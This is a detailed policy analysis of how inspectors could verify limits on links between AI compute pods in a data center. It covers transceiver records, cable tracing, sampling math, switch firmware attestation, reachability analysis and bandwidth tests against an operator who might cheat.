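A transceiver has a small memory chip that stores its maker, part number, serial number, date of manufacture and supported speeds. The switch reads this memory when someone plugs the module in. An inspector can read it with a handheld device instead of relying on the operator's switch. But the data is easy to change. Some switches reject transceivers from other brands, so companies that sell cheaper substitutes routinely rewrite the memory to match. They also sell small programming devices that let customers do this themselves in seconds. A duplicate serial number therefore shows that something is wrong, but a serial number that matches the inventory is only weak evidence that the module is the one listed.

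The number of sockets on a switch is much harder to disguise, but a switch can have more links than sockets. For example, Cisco's main switch has 64 sockets, and each can serve two 400 Gb/s cables.

Neighbor discovery is the quickest way to compare thousands of links with the port map. Ethernet equipment commonly uses the Link Layer Discovery Protocol, in which each port sends the name of its device and port, typically every 30 seconds, and the device at the other end stores it. In InfiniBand networks, a central program called the subnet manager maps the connections before normal traffic can flow. These records are good for finding honest mistakes but are poor evidence against a cheater, because the Ethernet messages carry no proof of who sent them, and an administrator can rename a device or turn the messages off on one port. A separate InfiniBand network with its own subnet manager would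 not appear in the first network's map.

### Light meters and unplugged cables

A light meter can help an inspector who doubts a transceiver's label. Cisco's 400 Gb/s fiber transceivers send light down four strands, each carrying 100 Gb/s, while its 100 Gb/s fiber transceivers use only one. If a module's memory lists it as a 100 Gb/s model but it sends light down four strands, the memory is wrong. Light on only one strand is weaker evidence of a 100 Gb/s model, since software can switch off individual lasers. The meter also can't distinguish four strands at 100 Gb/s from four at 200 Gb/s in newer equipment, because it measures brightness, not data rate.

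To find out where a cable goes, the inspector unplugs one end while a colleague with a light meter waits at the port where the other end should be. The light there should disappear at once. This works even if every label and software record is false. The test doesn't have to interrupt service, because Nvidia says clusters with two planes can continue at half their bandwidth when a cable fails.

Inspectors could also unplug a pod's only permitted connection and check whether the pod can still exchange data with other pods. If it can, there is a hidden link. If not, that is much weaker evidence that no hidden link exists, because the operator could have programmed one to stop transmitting whenever the permitted connection fails.

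### When the records don't match

Every large data center has some records that are out of date. Even in Cisco's published design, the text for the four-rack version specifies four upper-level switches per plane, while the parts tables list three. If 1 percent of the entries for 6,016 cables were wrong, a full inspection would find about 60 mismatches. An agreement would soon collapse if it treated every mismatch as a violation, but ignoring them all would let a cheater pass off real violations as record errors.

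The response should depend on what the mismatch would allow. A wrong serial number on a cable inside a pod needs only to be corrected. A fast link between two pods is much more serious, because a compliant cluster has none. The inspectors and the operator would photograph the connection together, leave it untouched, and test it as described above. The operator would then have a fixed time, perhaps two days, to explain it.

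If tests are inconclusive, inspectors can interview the technicians separately and compare their accounts. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider such interviews simple and well established, but warn that their value depends on how well accomplices lie. They also suggest that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation. Without such a rule, an operator with something to hide would do best to refuse.

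### How many pods to inspect

In a large cluster, inspectors may have time to examine only some of the pods closely. Suppose an operator has 80 pods and has secretly joined 10 of them, and the inspectors choose 20 at random. The other 60 escape inspection. The chance that all 10 joined pods are among those 60 is

(60/80) × (59/79) × (58/78) × … × (51/71) ≈ 0.046,

with one factor for each joined pod. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 percent chance of examining at least one.

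This assumes that the inspectors can recognize a joined pod, which could be difficult. A single 400 Gb/s cable could send the 16 GB gradient of Llama 3.1 8B in a third of a second, so the operator might need to add only one cable per pod rather than refit all 144 compute cables in each rack. The inspectors would have to spot that cable among more than a hundred sockets, or find a network card that is not in the inventory.

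| Joined pods | Pods inspected | Chance of recognizing a joined pod | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 100% | 95% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 20 | 100% | 44% |
| 2 | 62 | 100% | 95% |

Small groups of joined pods are harder to find, and they can still reach the draft agreement's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. If each pod is a GB200 rack running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, two joined racks would reach it in about 90 days. Three monthly inspections of 20 random pods would have an 82 percent chance of finding them in that time. Ten joined racks would need only 18 days, so they could start and finish between two monthly visits. Monthly inspections therefore have to be combined with cameras and seals.

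The calculation also assumes that nothing changes between the announcement and the inspection. If the operator has joined ten pods with one cable each, one technician could remove the evidence in minutes. Notice periods in existing treaties would often be too long. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and can then take up to 108 hours before it lets them inside the site's perimeter. Under an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives nuclear inspectors wider access, inspectors who are already at a site for another inspection can ask to see any place on it with two hours' notice.

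New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that ended in February 2026, offers a better model. It restricted the movement of missiles and other treaty items at a site starting one hour after inspectors named the site. At a data center, the freeze would have to begin as soon as the operator was notified, and only cameras already in the hall could confirm that the operator had complied.

The inspectors should also choose the pods after they arrive, for example by rolling dice in front of the operator, so that nobody can prepare those pods in advance. If the operator says that a chosen pod is closed for maintenance, the inspectors should count it as uninspected and guard it until they can get in. Otherwise, the operator could hide the ten joined pods by claiming that they are under repair.

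### Empty ports, dark fiber and spare parts

An inspector who checks only the links in use will miss how quickly the operator could add others. In Cisco's 16-rack design, each of the 64 lower-level compute switches uses 36 of its 64 sockets. The other 28 are empty, for a total of 1,792 across the network, which is enough for 3,584 more cables at 400 Gb/s. They are empty for ordinary reasons, such as how the design divides accelerators among switches. Under an interconnect limit, though, it is safest to remove any compute switch that the pods don't need. If a switch has to stay, the inspectors can block and seal its unused sockets.

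Dark fiber is installed fiber that the operator isn't using. Builders often lay more than they need, because an extra strand costs little compared with opening up cable routes later. A short patch cable may then be enough to give two pods a fast connection, and a light meter will detect nothing on the strand until someone plugs that cable in. An inspector can find where a dark strand goes by shining visible light into one end and looking for it at the other. A reflectometer, which sends a pulse of light and times the reflections, can show from one end roughly how long the strand is and where it has joints.

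Permitted cables can contain dark fiber too. The 400 Gb/s fiber links in Cisco's design use a 12-position connector but need only eight strands, four in each direction. If the cable has 12 strands, the four unused ones could carry two more connections. A port map that lists cables but not strands would not show those connections.

Spare transceivers matter because an operator with enough of them on site could refit a large cluster in about a day instead of waiting weeks for delivery.

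An agreement could limit the number of spare transceivers to what repairs require. If 2 percent of the 6,440 transceivers in Cisco's full design failed each year, the operator would need about 130 replacements, or 11 a month. A cluster with no fast links between pods would need far fewer. The inspectors could record the spares by serial number, keep them in a store with two locks, and release a new one only in exchange for a broken one. They would have to keep or destroy the broken module, since someone could easily copy a valid serial number from its memory.

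Such controls work much better against the refitting of a whole cluster than against a few secret links. Connecting ten pods to one switch with a cable each would take only about 15 transceivers of the types Cisco uses. These would fit in a small bag, and many companies sell them. Searching people at the door would probably help more than tracking every transceiver in the world.

### Switches with built-in optics

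Some newer switches have no removable transceivers. In a switch with co-packaged optics, the optical parts sit beside the switch chip in the same package, and the operator plugs fibers directly into the front. This saves power because the electrical signals travel only a short distance. Nvidia announced such switches in March 2025, including an InfiniBand model with 144 ports of 800 Gb/s.

This removes a useful control for inspectors. They have no module to count, read with an independent device or lock away, and an unused port needs only a fiber to become a fast link. Information about the optics comes mainly from the switch's own software, so inspectors have to check that software too. They would have to control the switches themselves, which are at least larger and far fewer than transceivers.

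The lasers offer a partial substitute. Nvidia's InfiniBand model keeps them in 18 removable modules, because lasers fail more often than the other parts. Each module supplies eight ports on average, so an inspector could disable groups of ports by removing modules. The servers still use ordinary transceivers at their end of each cable. In Cisco's compute network, 1,152 of the 4,608 transceivers are in the servers. If the switches had built-in optics, only those 1,152 would be left to remove, but removing them would still disconnect every accelerator from the network.

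### Protecting the operator's secrets

The port map is sensitive even though it contains no weights, code or user data, the secrets that Baker and colleagues most want verification to protect. A rival could use the number of accelerators in a pod to estimate the largest model the operator serves, the storage links to get an idea of how much data the operator handles, and the serial numbers to identify its suppliers. The map would also help a saboteur choose targets. In Cisco's 16-rack design, for example, all traffic between the racks and the main storage system passes through four switches.

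States have accepted comparable risks before. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, and that nearly all states disclose their nuclear energy facilities.

Arms control treaties have made on-site inspections tolerable partly through managed access, which lets the host shield sensitive things as long as inspectors can still check what they came to check. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers during a challenge inspection. The host can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. New START let each side cover the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

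In a data center, the operator could turn off screens, cover customers' names and replace descriptive port names with random codes. The inspectors could use measuring equipment that both sides had examined, and leave it and their notes in a jointly locked room when they go home.

The operator might not have to reveal the whole port map. It could make a separate map for each pod, add a long random number to each, and give the inspectors only a cryptographic fingerprint of every map. After the inspectors had drawn their 20 pods, the operator would hand over those 20 maps with their random numbers. The inspectors could then use the fingerprints to check that the operator had not altered the maps after the draw, and the other 60 maps would stay secret. But repeated inspections would gradually reveal most of the cluster, unless the operator rearranged it between inspections.

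Shielding can also hide a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore requires a host that withholds full access to make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way. Doing so is easier for an interconnect limit than for most rules on AI. If the operator covers a cabinet, inspectors can still count the cables entering it and trace each to its other end, though they would need another way to rule out a radio inside. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, so this part of its managed-access rules has been tested in exercises but not in a real dispute.

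## Confirming switch settings and firmware

Inspectors can trace cables to establish that a pod has one 1 Gb/s port and no other connection to the outside. They can't see whether the traffic shaper limits that port to 1 Mb/s, because the shaper's rate is a switch setting, like port speeds and network segments. The simplest check is to query the switch, but altered firmware could report 1 Mb/s while passing data at full speed. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) calls this the "Lying Endpoint" problem.

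Inspectors can respond with the kinds of check in this table. Each relies less on the switch than the one above it, and most take more work.

| Check | What the inspector has to trust | What may go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Read the settings through the switch | All of the switch's software | Any false reading |
| Signed attestation | The signing chip, its key and the manufacturer | Later changes, added hardware |
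| Read the memory chips directly | The memory chips and the reading tool | Code stored elsewhere on the board |
| Reinstall agreed firmware under supervision | The processors on the board | Altered hardware |
| Replace the switch | The inspector's own supplier | Tampering after installation |

### Finding every path the settings allow

Even an accurate copy of the settings is hard to check by eye, because whether two pods can exchange data depends on the settings of every switch between them. Sending test packets isn't enough either, because there are too many possible headers to try. A switch can filter ordinary internet traffic on 104 bits of each packet's header (its addresses, port numbers and protocol), which gives about 2 × 10³¹ combinations.

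Header space analysis, which Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown published in 2012, analyzes sets of packets at once. It treats a header as a string of bits and writes x for any bit that could be either 0 or 1. It models each switch as a function that takes the set of headers arriving at a port and returns the set that leaves, along with the ports they leave from. It starts with every packet pod A could send and applies these functions along every possible route. If the set that reaches pod B is empty on all routes, A cannot send packets to B under those settings.

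Suppose addresses have only two bits: 00 for the gateway that handles users' requests, 01 for pod A, 10 for pod B and 11 for a repair station. The switch connecting them applies the first rule that matches a packet.

| Rule | From | To | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | xx | 00 | Allow |
| 2 | 00 | xx | Allow |
| 3 | 01 | 1x | Allow |
| 4 | xx | xx | Block |

A technician added rule 3 during a repair so that pod A could send its logs to the repair station. The technician wrote 1x instead of 11 and forgot to remove the rule. The program starts with 01 → xx, which covers everything pod A can send. Rule 1 allows 01 → 00, which goes to the gateway. Rule 2 doesn't apply, because the source is not 00. Rule 3 allows 01 → 1x, which includes both 01 → 11 and 01 → 10, so pod A can send data to pod B. If the switch also lets replies through, as firewalls usually do, this rule gives the pods a two-way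 connection.

Kazemian and colleagues tried their program on Stanford University's main network, where checking whether one part could reach another took 13 seconds. One run finds everything a pod can reach, so a cluster of 80 pods would need 80 runs, or about 17 minutes at that speed.

Header space analysis works from forwarding tables, the lists a running switch uses to decide where to send each packet. Batfish, an open-source tool that researchers at Microsoft and two universities introduced in 2015, starts from the switches' settings files instead. It simulates how the switches would exchange routes, works out the resulting forwarding tables, and then computes the paths packets would take. Inspectors could run Batfish on the files the operator gives them and compare the predicted tables with those they read from the switches. If the tables differ, either Batfish has modeled the switch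 wrongly or the switch is not running the declared settings.

Both methods compute whether data can pass but not how fast, so inspectors have to check the shaper's rate on each permitted path separately. The analysis also stops at the edge of the network, so it misses data that a shared storage server copies from one pod to another. Inspectors should count two pods as joined if any chain of uncapped connections links them, including a chain that runs through servers. Batfish is designed for Ethernet and internet protocols, so InfiniBand clusters would need a different tool. Header space analysis could probably be adapted to InfiniBand, because it doesn't depend on what the header bits mean.

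### How attestation works

Analyzing the settings achieves little if the operator hands over one file and runs another. Attestation can help link the file to the switch, because a separate chip signs a statement of what the switch loaded. In a guide from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Fedorkow and colleagues describe this for network equipment that contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own keys.

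1. **Measurement.** As the switch starts, each program computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the next one before launching it and sends the fingerprint to the TPM. The TPM updates one of its registers to *R*new = *H*(*R*old ‖ *m*), where *m* is the fingerprint, ‖ joins the two values end to end and *H* computes a new fingerprint of the result. No command sets the register to a chosen value, so a program that starts later can't erase the record of an earlier one.
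2. **Challenge.** The inspector sends a new random number of up to 32 bytes.
3. **Report.** The TPM signs the register values and the random number with a private key that never leaves it. The switch adds a log of everything it measured.
4. **Comparison.** The inspector checks the signature and the random number, recalculates the register values from the log, and compares the log's fingerprints with reference values, which usually come from the manufacturer. An old report would contain the wrong random number, and an edited log would give the wrong register values.

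Manufacturers usually use separate registers for code and for settings, so a report can cover settings if the manufacturer chose to measure them. The TPM has one key to prove the switch's identity and another to sign reports. Both keys' certificates contain the same serial number, so that a tampered switch can't prove its own identity and then pass on a report from an untampered one.

These checks depend on the first program to run, because nothing measures it. If an operator can replace that program, the later measurements can't be trusted.

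A switch also contains several processors that run their own firmware. Using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry association DMTF, one component can request another's certificates, send a challenge to confirm that the other component holds the matching private key, and then request signed measurements. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) defines version 1.4 of the protocol, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) made it an international standard. This may help a rival government accept the protocol, although a malicious chip could follow it perfectly and still report false measurements.

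### What Nvidia's equipment reports

Nvidia lists everything that a GB200 switch tray, which contains NVLink switches, can attest. The list covers the firmware of the management controller, the main processor, a programmable chip and the NVLink switch chips, as well as the startup programs and some startup settings. It doesn't include port speeds, routing or data rates. A valid report therefore shows that the tray has genuine firmware, but the operator could have configured that firmware in any way it supports. The random number is also optional in one of Nvidia's commands, and the tray generates its own if it doesn't receive one. Inspectors would have to insist on supplying the number themselves to tell a new report from an old one.

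Network cards and DPUs matter more than NVLink switches for capping traffic that leaves the rack. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says its three latest generations of ConnectX network cards and the BlueField-3 DPU support SPDM attestation. If the manufacturer built the cap into these devices' firmware, the firmware's fingerprint would cover the cap and no setting could raise it.

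Verifying firmware locks on the accelerators themselves requires evidence from every accelerator. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) dates to May 2026, can collect this evidence through a small program on each server. The program collects signed measurements from the accelerators and sends them to Nvidia, which compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia runs these checks daily or on demand, but only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin accelerators. H100s can attest through Nvidia's confidential computing system, but Fleet Intelligence does not check them.

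According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, accelerator attestation results include the driver version, the startup firmware version, and whether the measurements match the reference values. Outsiders can't always tell what a match covers. One developer who had studied the attestation code still had to ask on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* Governments would need a precise answer before relying on those measurements in a treaty.

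Nvidia certifies the devices' keys and supplies the reference values. Inspectors can download those values from a public service, as an IETF page describes, and make the comparison on their own computers. But a Chinese inspector in an American data center would still depend on an American company to identify both the genuine devices and the acceptable firmware. If Nvidia signed special firmware for American clusters and published its fingerprint, that firmware would pass the comparison. The parties could guard against this by agreeing on one version in advance and rejecting all others, though that version might contain a hidden function.

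It's also difficult to show that a set of valid reports comes from one particular rack. Nvidia says that confidential computing covers the entire Vera Rubin rack. In a talk abstract, two Nvidia engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), list the problems they met in extending attestation to whole racks, including how to bind components together so that nobody can relay reports or substitute parts. They also mention inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for deciding which reports to accept.

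### What a valid report leaves open

A switch's shaper rate can change within a minute of the switch passing an attestation check. Fedorkow and colleagues cover verifying what a switch loaded at startup, but continuous checking of running software is outside their scope.

More frequent checks would help if the switch could report its current settings. In Scher and Thiergart's calculation, low-communication training exchanges updates every 620 seconds. Suppose the operator lifts the cap for 10 seconds for each exchange, and the inspector sends 24 challenges a day at random moments. Each challenge has a 1.6 percent chance of arriving while the cap is off. The chance that at least one does is 32 percent over a day and 93 percent over a week. These figures are optimistic, because the challenges travel over the operator's network and the operator might delay them until it has restored the cap.

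A more reliable method is to record every change of settings in a TPM register. If the register starts at *R*₀, raising the rate changes it to *R*₁ = *H*(*R*₀ ‖ fast), and lowering the rate again changes it to *R*₂ = *H*(*R*₁ ‖ slow). *R*₂ differs from *R*₀, so a weekly check would reveal even a 10-second change. Most TPM registers clear only at a restart, and reports from current TPMs include a restart count. The method depends on the firmware recording every change, so inspectors would have to examine the firmware once and then confirm its fingerprint at each check.

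Attestation also doesn't reveal hardware outside the chain of measurements. Fedorkow and colleagues exclude a device's location and connectivity. If an operator joined two pods through an additional switch, the reports from the declared switches could stay the same. A new network card inside a declared switch might appear in the startup log if it has its own startup firmware, but inspectors shouldn't count on it. They still have to trace cables and open some cases.

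Fedorkow and colleagues warn that if someone steals a genuine TPM, along with the key it holds, and puts it in a counterfeit device, the counterfeit may become indistinguishable from the original. They advise the owner to protect the device physically. This makes sense for a company guarding its own network, but in an agreement between rivals, the owner is the party with a reason to move the chip.

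Academic research in 2025 showed that physical access is a serious threat. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed that someone with physical access could attack the attestation keys of certain Intel server processors, as Intel acknowledges. Battering RAM, from researchers in Belgium and the UK, bypassed the protections of both Intel and AMD cloud processors, according to SecurityWeek. In October, TEE.fail extended the WireTap work to newer Intel and AMD processors. The researchers told SecurityWeek that TEE.fail also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on those processors.

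*TEE.fail* (2025) reports that Intel considers such physical attacks outside the scope of what its products protect against. The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMD takes the same position and plans no mitigations. However, the operator of an inspected cluster has the physical access these attacks require. The findings concern server processors, so they don't show that the separate security chips in switches would fail in the same way. But the findings came from university teams, and a state could devote far more people and equipment to the same problem.

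### Memory chips, reinstallation and replacement

Inspectors who don't trust the signing chip can read the firmware directly from the memory chips on the circuit board. They turn the switch off, copy each chip's contents with a reader and compare them with the agreed version. Because the switch's software isn't running, it can't alter the result. There may be many chips to read. In Nvidia's GB200 switch tray, for example, five components each have two external firmware stores. Their security chips also have internal memory, which an external reader normally can't reach. The operating system and settings are usually on a drive that also holds logs, so inspectors would have to compare them file by file.

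Reading the memory chips directly shows what they store, but a processor could run hidden code from its internal memory. An altered memory chip could return one version of its contents to the reading device and another to the switch.

In a supervised reinstallation, inspectors overwrite the switch's firmware, so they don't have to recognize whether it is bad. Both sides first agree on the firmware and the settings file, and each computes the fingerprints on its own computers. The inspectors then write the firmware to the memory chips while the switch is off. Using the switch's own update function would be quicker, but altered firmware could stay in place and falsely report that the new version was installed. Afterwards the inspectors start the switch, request an attestation report and analyze the settings. They should keep a copy of the old contents, since reinstallation would otherwise destroy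 evidence of a violation.

At half an hour per switch, one team would need about 50 hours for all 99 switches in Cisco's 16-rack design. If the operator had removed the compute network, 17 switches would remain, and the team could finish in under nine hours. On a switch with secure boot, the team can install only firmware the manufacturer has signed.

Replacing the switch with one the inspectors supply removes most doubts about its hardware, at least until they leave it in the operator's hall. This is most practical for the device that limits a pod's traffic. If each of the 16 racks were a pod with a single outside connection, the inspectors would need to supply only 16 limiters. But the operator would then have a rival's device on every pod's only outside connection.

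### When neither side trusts the other's tools

An operator has good reason to distrust an inspector's equipment, because a memory reader could copy the operator's keys or plant malicious code, and a limiter could record traffic or cut it off. If the operator supplies the reader instead, the inspector has to worry that it could display the expected fingerprint regardless of what the chip contains.

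The limiter is the easier case because it only has to count bytes. The operator can encrypt all traffic before it reaches the device, so the device cannot read users' requests. A rival could still learn the amount and timing of the traffic.

For everything else, the parties could build open firmware together. Each side would compile the published source code on its own computers. With a reproducible build process, both would get the same file, so neither could secretly add something during compilation. The code for a simple limiter might be short enough to examine line by line. The code for a full switch is much harder to examine. For example, SONiC, an open-source switch operating system that Microsoft started, runs on Linux, which has millions of lines of code. SONiC also often needs closed software from the maker of the switch chip.

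Open firmware also leaves the hardware unverified. Baker and colleagues call for thoroughly vetted open-source hardware designs for secure boot, but they list checking that a scanned chip matches its published design as an unsolved problem. Researchers in nuclear arms control have had a similar problem with instruments for inspecting warheads. In 2019 Kütt and Glaser described a prototype instrument that used the 6502, a processor from the 1970s. They chose it because its designers could hardly have planned a back door for warhead inspections. A tight bandwidth cap makes similarly simple electronics more practical for a limiter, although the limiter would probably need a faster chip than the 6502.

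Duplicate checks avoid the need for a device that both sides trust. Each side reads the same memory chip with its own reader, runs its own copy of the settings analysis, and writes down its result before seeing the other's. To protect the operator, the inspectors could bring ten identical readers and let the operator choose five at random to take apart. If three of the ten were rigged, the operator would have a 92 percent chance of selecting at least one, though it would still have to recognize the tampering. The readers used in the inspection would stay on site so the inspectors couldn't use them to carry away the operator's data. If the two results disagreed, both sides would repeat the reading to rule out a bad connection, then seal the chip for joint examination.

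Duplicate checks could begin much sooner than a joint firmware project because they use existing equipment. They protect against false readings, but not against a flaw such as a back door in the version the parties accepted, because two accurate readings of that version will still agree. Joint development gives both sides a chance to find such a flaw in the source code.

The limiter can avoid this weakness if the parties use Lucid Computing's arrangement of two shapers in series, one from each side. Data can pass no faster than the slower shaper allows, so a back door in the operator's device could not raise the cap. Either side could, however, interrupt the service by turning its device off. The inspector would still need to know that data cannot leave the pod by another route and that nobody has tampered with the inspector's limiter.

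## Measuring bandwidth with test traffic

Inspectors can also test a bandwidth cap directly by sending data through the link and timing the transfer. This checks the limiter, its settings and the cables together. It quickly reveals simple mistakes, such as a shaper set to 1 MB/s instead of 1 Mb/s.

Ordinary traffic doesn't show how fast a link is, because a fast link may be nearly idle. In the training runs by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, data crossed the 100 Gb/s link in bursts close to its full speed, but the 15-second readings averaged only about a fifth of that. *FlashFlow* (Traudt, Jansen and Johnson, 2020) found a similar gap in Tor, a network of volunteer-run relays that hides who its users communicate with. The relays estimated their capacity from the fastest traffic they had recently carried. After the researchers flooded 4,867 relays with test data for 20 seconds each, the network's estimated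 capacity rose by about half.

### What the standard tools measure

Point-to-point tests measure the link between two machines. The usual tool for InfiniBand is perftest. *Open Fabrics Enterprise Distribution (OFED) Performance Tests README for OFED 3.0* (2015) describes it as a set of small benchmarks for tuning and checking equipment. Perftest uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards copy data between two machines' memories with little work by their processors. The program runs on both machines, and a manual page from EuroLinux advises using the same version on each. For connections between individual accelerators, Nvidia's *Performance and tuning* recommends nvbandwidth. An inspector could use it to find which accelerators can reach each other at NVLink speed.

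Collective tests measure operations that a group performs together. Nvidia's nccl-tests runs them with the same communication library that developers use for training. The most relevant operation is all-reduce, which AMD's *RDMA and RCCL Benchmarking* describes as combining data from all GPUs, for example by summing it, and returning the result. Data parallelism uses all-reduce to average gradients.

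In a common version, *n* members form a ring and divide a payload of size *S* into *n* pieces. They first pass pieces around the ring, adding their own data at each stop, until every member holds one finished sum. They then pass the finished pieces around so that everyone gets all of them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, works out the cost of the second phase in the documentation for its own accelerators: each member transfers *n* − 1 pieces of size *S*/*n*. The first phase costs the same, so each member sends

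2(*n* − 1)/*n* × *S*.

Dividing this by the link's speed gives the time the operation takes.

Suppose two pods exchange a 10 MB payload. With *n* = 2, the factor is 1, so each pod sends 10 MB and receives 10 MB. At 125 KB/s, the cap that Scher and Thiergart suggest, the exchange takes 80 seconds. At 400 Gb/s, it takes 0.2 milliseconds, plus a little time to start the transfer. If the operator is honest, the inspector can immediately tell the two links apart.

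A burst allowance can distort the result. If the shaper lets the first 7.5 MB through immediately, as in the earlier token-bucket example, the exchange takes 20 seconds and the link appears four times as fast as its cap. To avoid this, the inspector can send data for 30 seconds, record how much arrives in each second and take the median. Only the first second includes the burst, so the median is still 125 KB.

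Inspectors can easily read the wrong figure in larger groups. With 80 pods the factor is 1.975, and the same 10 MB payload takes 158 seconds. The software reports an "algorithm bandwidth" of 63 KB/s, which is the payload divided by the time, and a "bus bandwidth" of 125 KB/s, which is that rate multiplied by the factor. A reply to the forum question *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?* explains that bus bandwidth is only a calculated figure, provided so that users can compare it with the speed of the hardware. Inspectors should use bus bandwidth, because algorithm bandwidth makes the links look about half as fast as they are.

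Collective tests are poor at finding a link that is too fast. Data moves around the ring at the pace of the slowest link, so if 79 of the 80 pods had secret fast links and one was capped, the result would still be about 125 KB/s. This suits developers, who want to find slow links that hold back training. Inspectors want to find the fastest link, so they should test the pods in pairs. With 40 of the 3,160 pairs tested at a time, 79 rounds of 30 seconds would cover them all in about 40 minutes.

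The inspectors also need every result, not a summary. Cisco reports the 1st and 99th percentiles in its own tests of links between accelerators, to represent the slowest and fastest connections. With 3,160 pairs, about 31 could be faster than the 99th percentile, and this summary wouldn't show their speeds.

### Why a slow result proves little

Test traffic gives only a lower bound on a link's bandwidth, so a slow result doesn't prove that the link is slow. The operator can't make data move faster than the hardware allows, but may control the servers at both ends and the switches between them, and could hold back the traffic at any of these points.

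Researchers routinely slow down fast links for legitimate reasons. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on training with little communication, used standard Linux software to limit the connections between eight GPU workers to speeds from 10 Gb/s down to 1 Gb/s. In another experiment, the workers communicated without limits for five minutes, and then a program capped only the traffic between certain groups. A speed test between those groups would have given a low result after the change, although the hardware was the same.

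The researchers also turned off the workers' other ways of exchanging data so that traffic could not bypass the caps. This was good experimental practice, but a benchmark measures only the routes it is configured to use, so an operator could run the test over a capped network and leave out a faster one.

### Speed tests for Tor

Tor's designers have worked on adversarial speed tests because some relay owners have a reason to cheat. Tor sends more users through relays with more capacity, so someone who wants to spy on users can reach more of them by exaggerating a relay's capacity. Tor's existing system relied partly on the relays' own reports, and attacks described in earlier research had inflated a relay's weight, which determines its share of users, by as much as 177 times.

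FlashFlow, Traudt and colleagues' replacement, makes a relay demonstrate its capacity. Several machines send the relay random data as fast as they can for 30 seconds, and it has to decrypt the data and send it back. The machines check a random selection of the replies, so they are very likely to catch a relay that skips the work. The relay can keep serving its users during the test, but their traffic may make up at most a quarter of the total. The relay reports the amount of user traffic itself, so a dishonest one could claim the full quarter while carrying none, which would inflate its result to 1/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33, times its true capacity. In trials over the internet, 95 percent of the results were within 11 percent of the correct value.

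In most of those trials, the researchers restricted the target machine to 10, 250, 500 or 750 Mb/s and treated that limit as the correct value, although the machine could forward about 890 Mb/s for Tor. FlashFlow measured the restricted rate. That is the right rate for Tor's purposes because it shows how much traffic a relay will carry, but an inspector checking a cap needs to know how much the link could carry. A machine restricted to 10 Mb/s would look compliant with a 10 Mb/s cap, even though its owner could raise the rate to about 890 Mb/s by changing a setting.

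Traudt and colleagues did consider results that are too low, but they had in mind an outsider who floods an honest relay during its test. Unlike a relay trying to attract users, the operator of an inference-only cluster has a reason to understate its own capacity.

FlashFlow's secret schedule is also less effective against operators who want a low result than against those who want a high one. FlashFlow tests each relay at a random time in every 24-hour period, and the relay's operator learns of the test only when it starts. Operators can't add capacity in 30 seconds, so to get a high result they have to keep that capacity available all day. To get a low result, they only have to slow the link down, which software can do in a fraction of a second.

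### Taking the operator's equipment out of the test

A slow result is better evidence when the inspector controls more of the equipment between the two ends of the test. The simplest step is to boot one server in each pod from a drive the inspector brings. The operator's operating system then doesn't run, so a cap like the one in *SPICE* can't affect the result.

The network cards, DPUs and switches would still run the operator's firmware, and any of them could slow the traffic. The operator would also have to let a rival's software run on its servers, so it would want to disconnect the drives and clear the memory first. Since a large model is spread over the whole rack, restarting one server interrupts the model and may require reloading it.

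Inspectors can use their own test instruments instead of the servers. Network engineers already have equipment that imitates the traffic of many accelerators, because buying the accelerators just to test a network would be too expensive, according to Tolly Group's *Testing Networks for AI* (2025), an interview with the instrument maker Teledyne LeCroy Xena. Keysight's *AI Data Center Fabric Test Methodology* describes a repeatable method for such tests. Both companies want to help operators find slow or overloaded links, but neither describes looking for links that are secretly fast.

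To test a limiter, the inspector would disconnect it from the pod and connect an instrument to each side. If one instrument sends random data at 1 Gb/s, the other should receive only 1 Mb/s. The inspector would then repeat the test in the other direction. Neither instrument needs access to the pod or to users' data, which makes this version much easier for the operator to accept. The instruments also don't need to be very fast. An ordinary laptop with a 1 Gb/s port could show that a link exceeds a 1 Mb/s cap by up to a thousandfold, more than enough to prove a violation.

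An inspector can also use an instrument to find the highest speed a port accepts. The inspector plugs it in and tries one speed at a time, starting with the fastest, until the port establishes a link. The copper ports in Cisco's design use the same plug for 1 Gb/s and 10 Gb/s connections, so the inspector can use this test to detect a 10 Gb/s port that was declared as 1 Gb/s.

A port that fails to run at 10 Gb/s may still be capable of it, because firmware or a setting could be limiting it. The best time for this test is just after a supervised reinstallation, when the inspectors know which firmware and settings the switch has. They could allow every speed, record which speeds work on each port, and then restore the agreed settings. Altered hardware could still have a hidden faster mode, so the inspectors would also need to identify the chip behind the port.

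### Testing without warning

Surprise tests prevent the operator from preparing by hand. Ansari considers surprise inspections usable today, though they are labor-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Ansari also cites a framework for auditing AI companies whose highest level of assurance includes short-notice inspections, destructive testing of sample hardware, and continuous monitoring for deception. The framework's designers consider that level as a whole not yet feasible.

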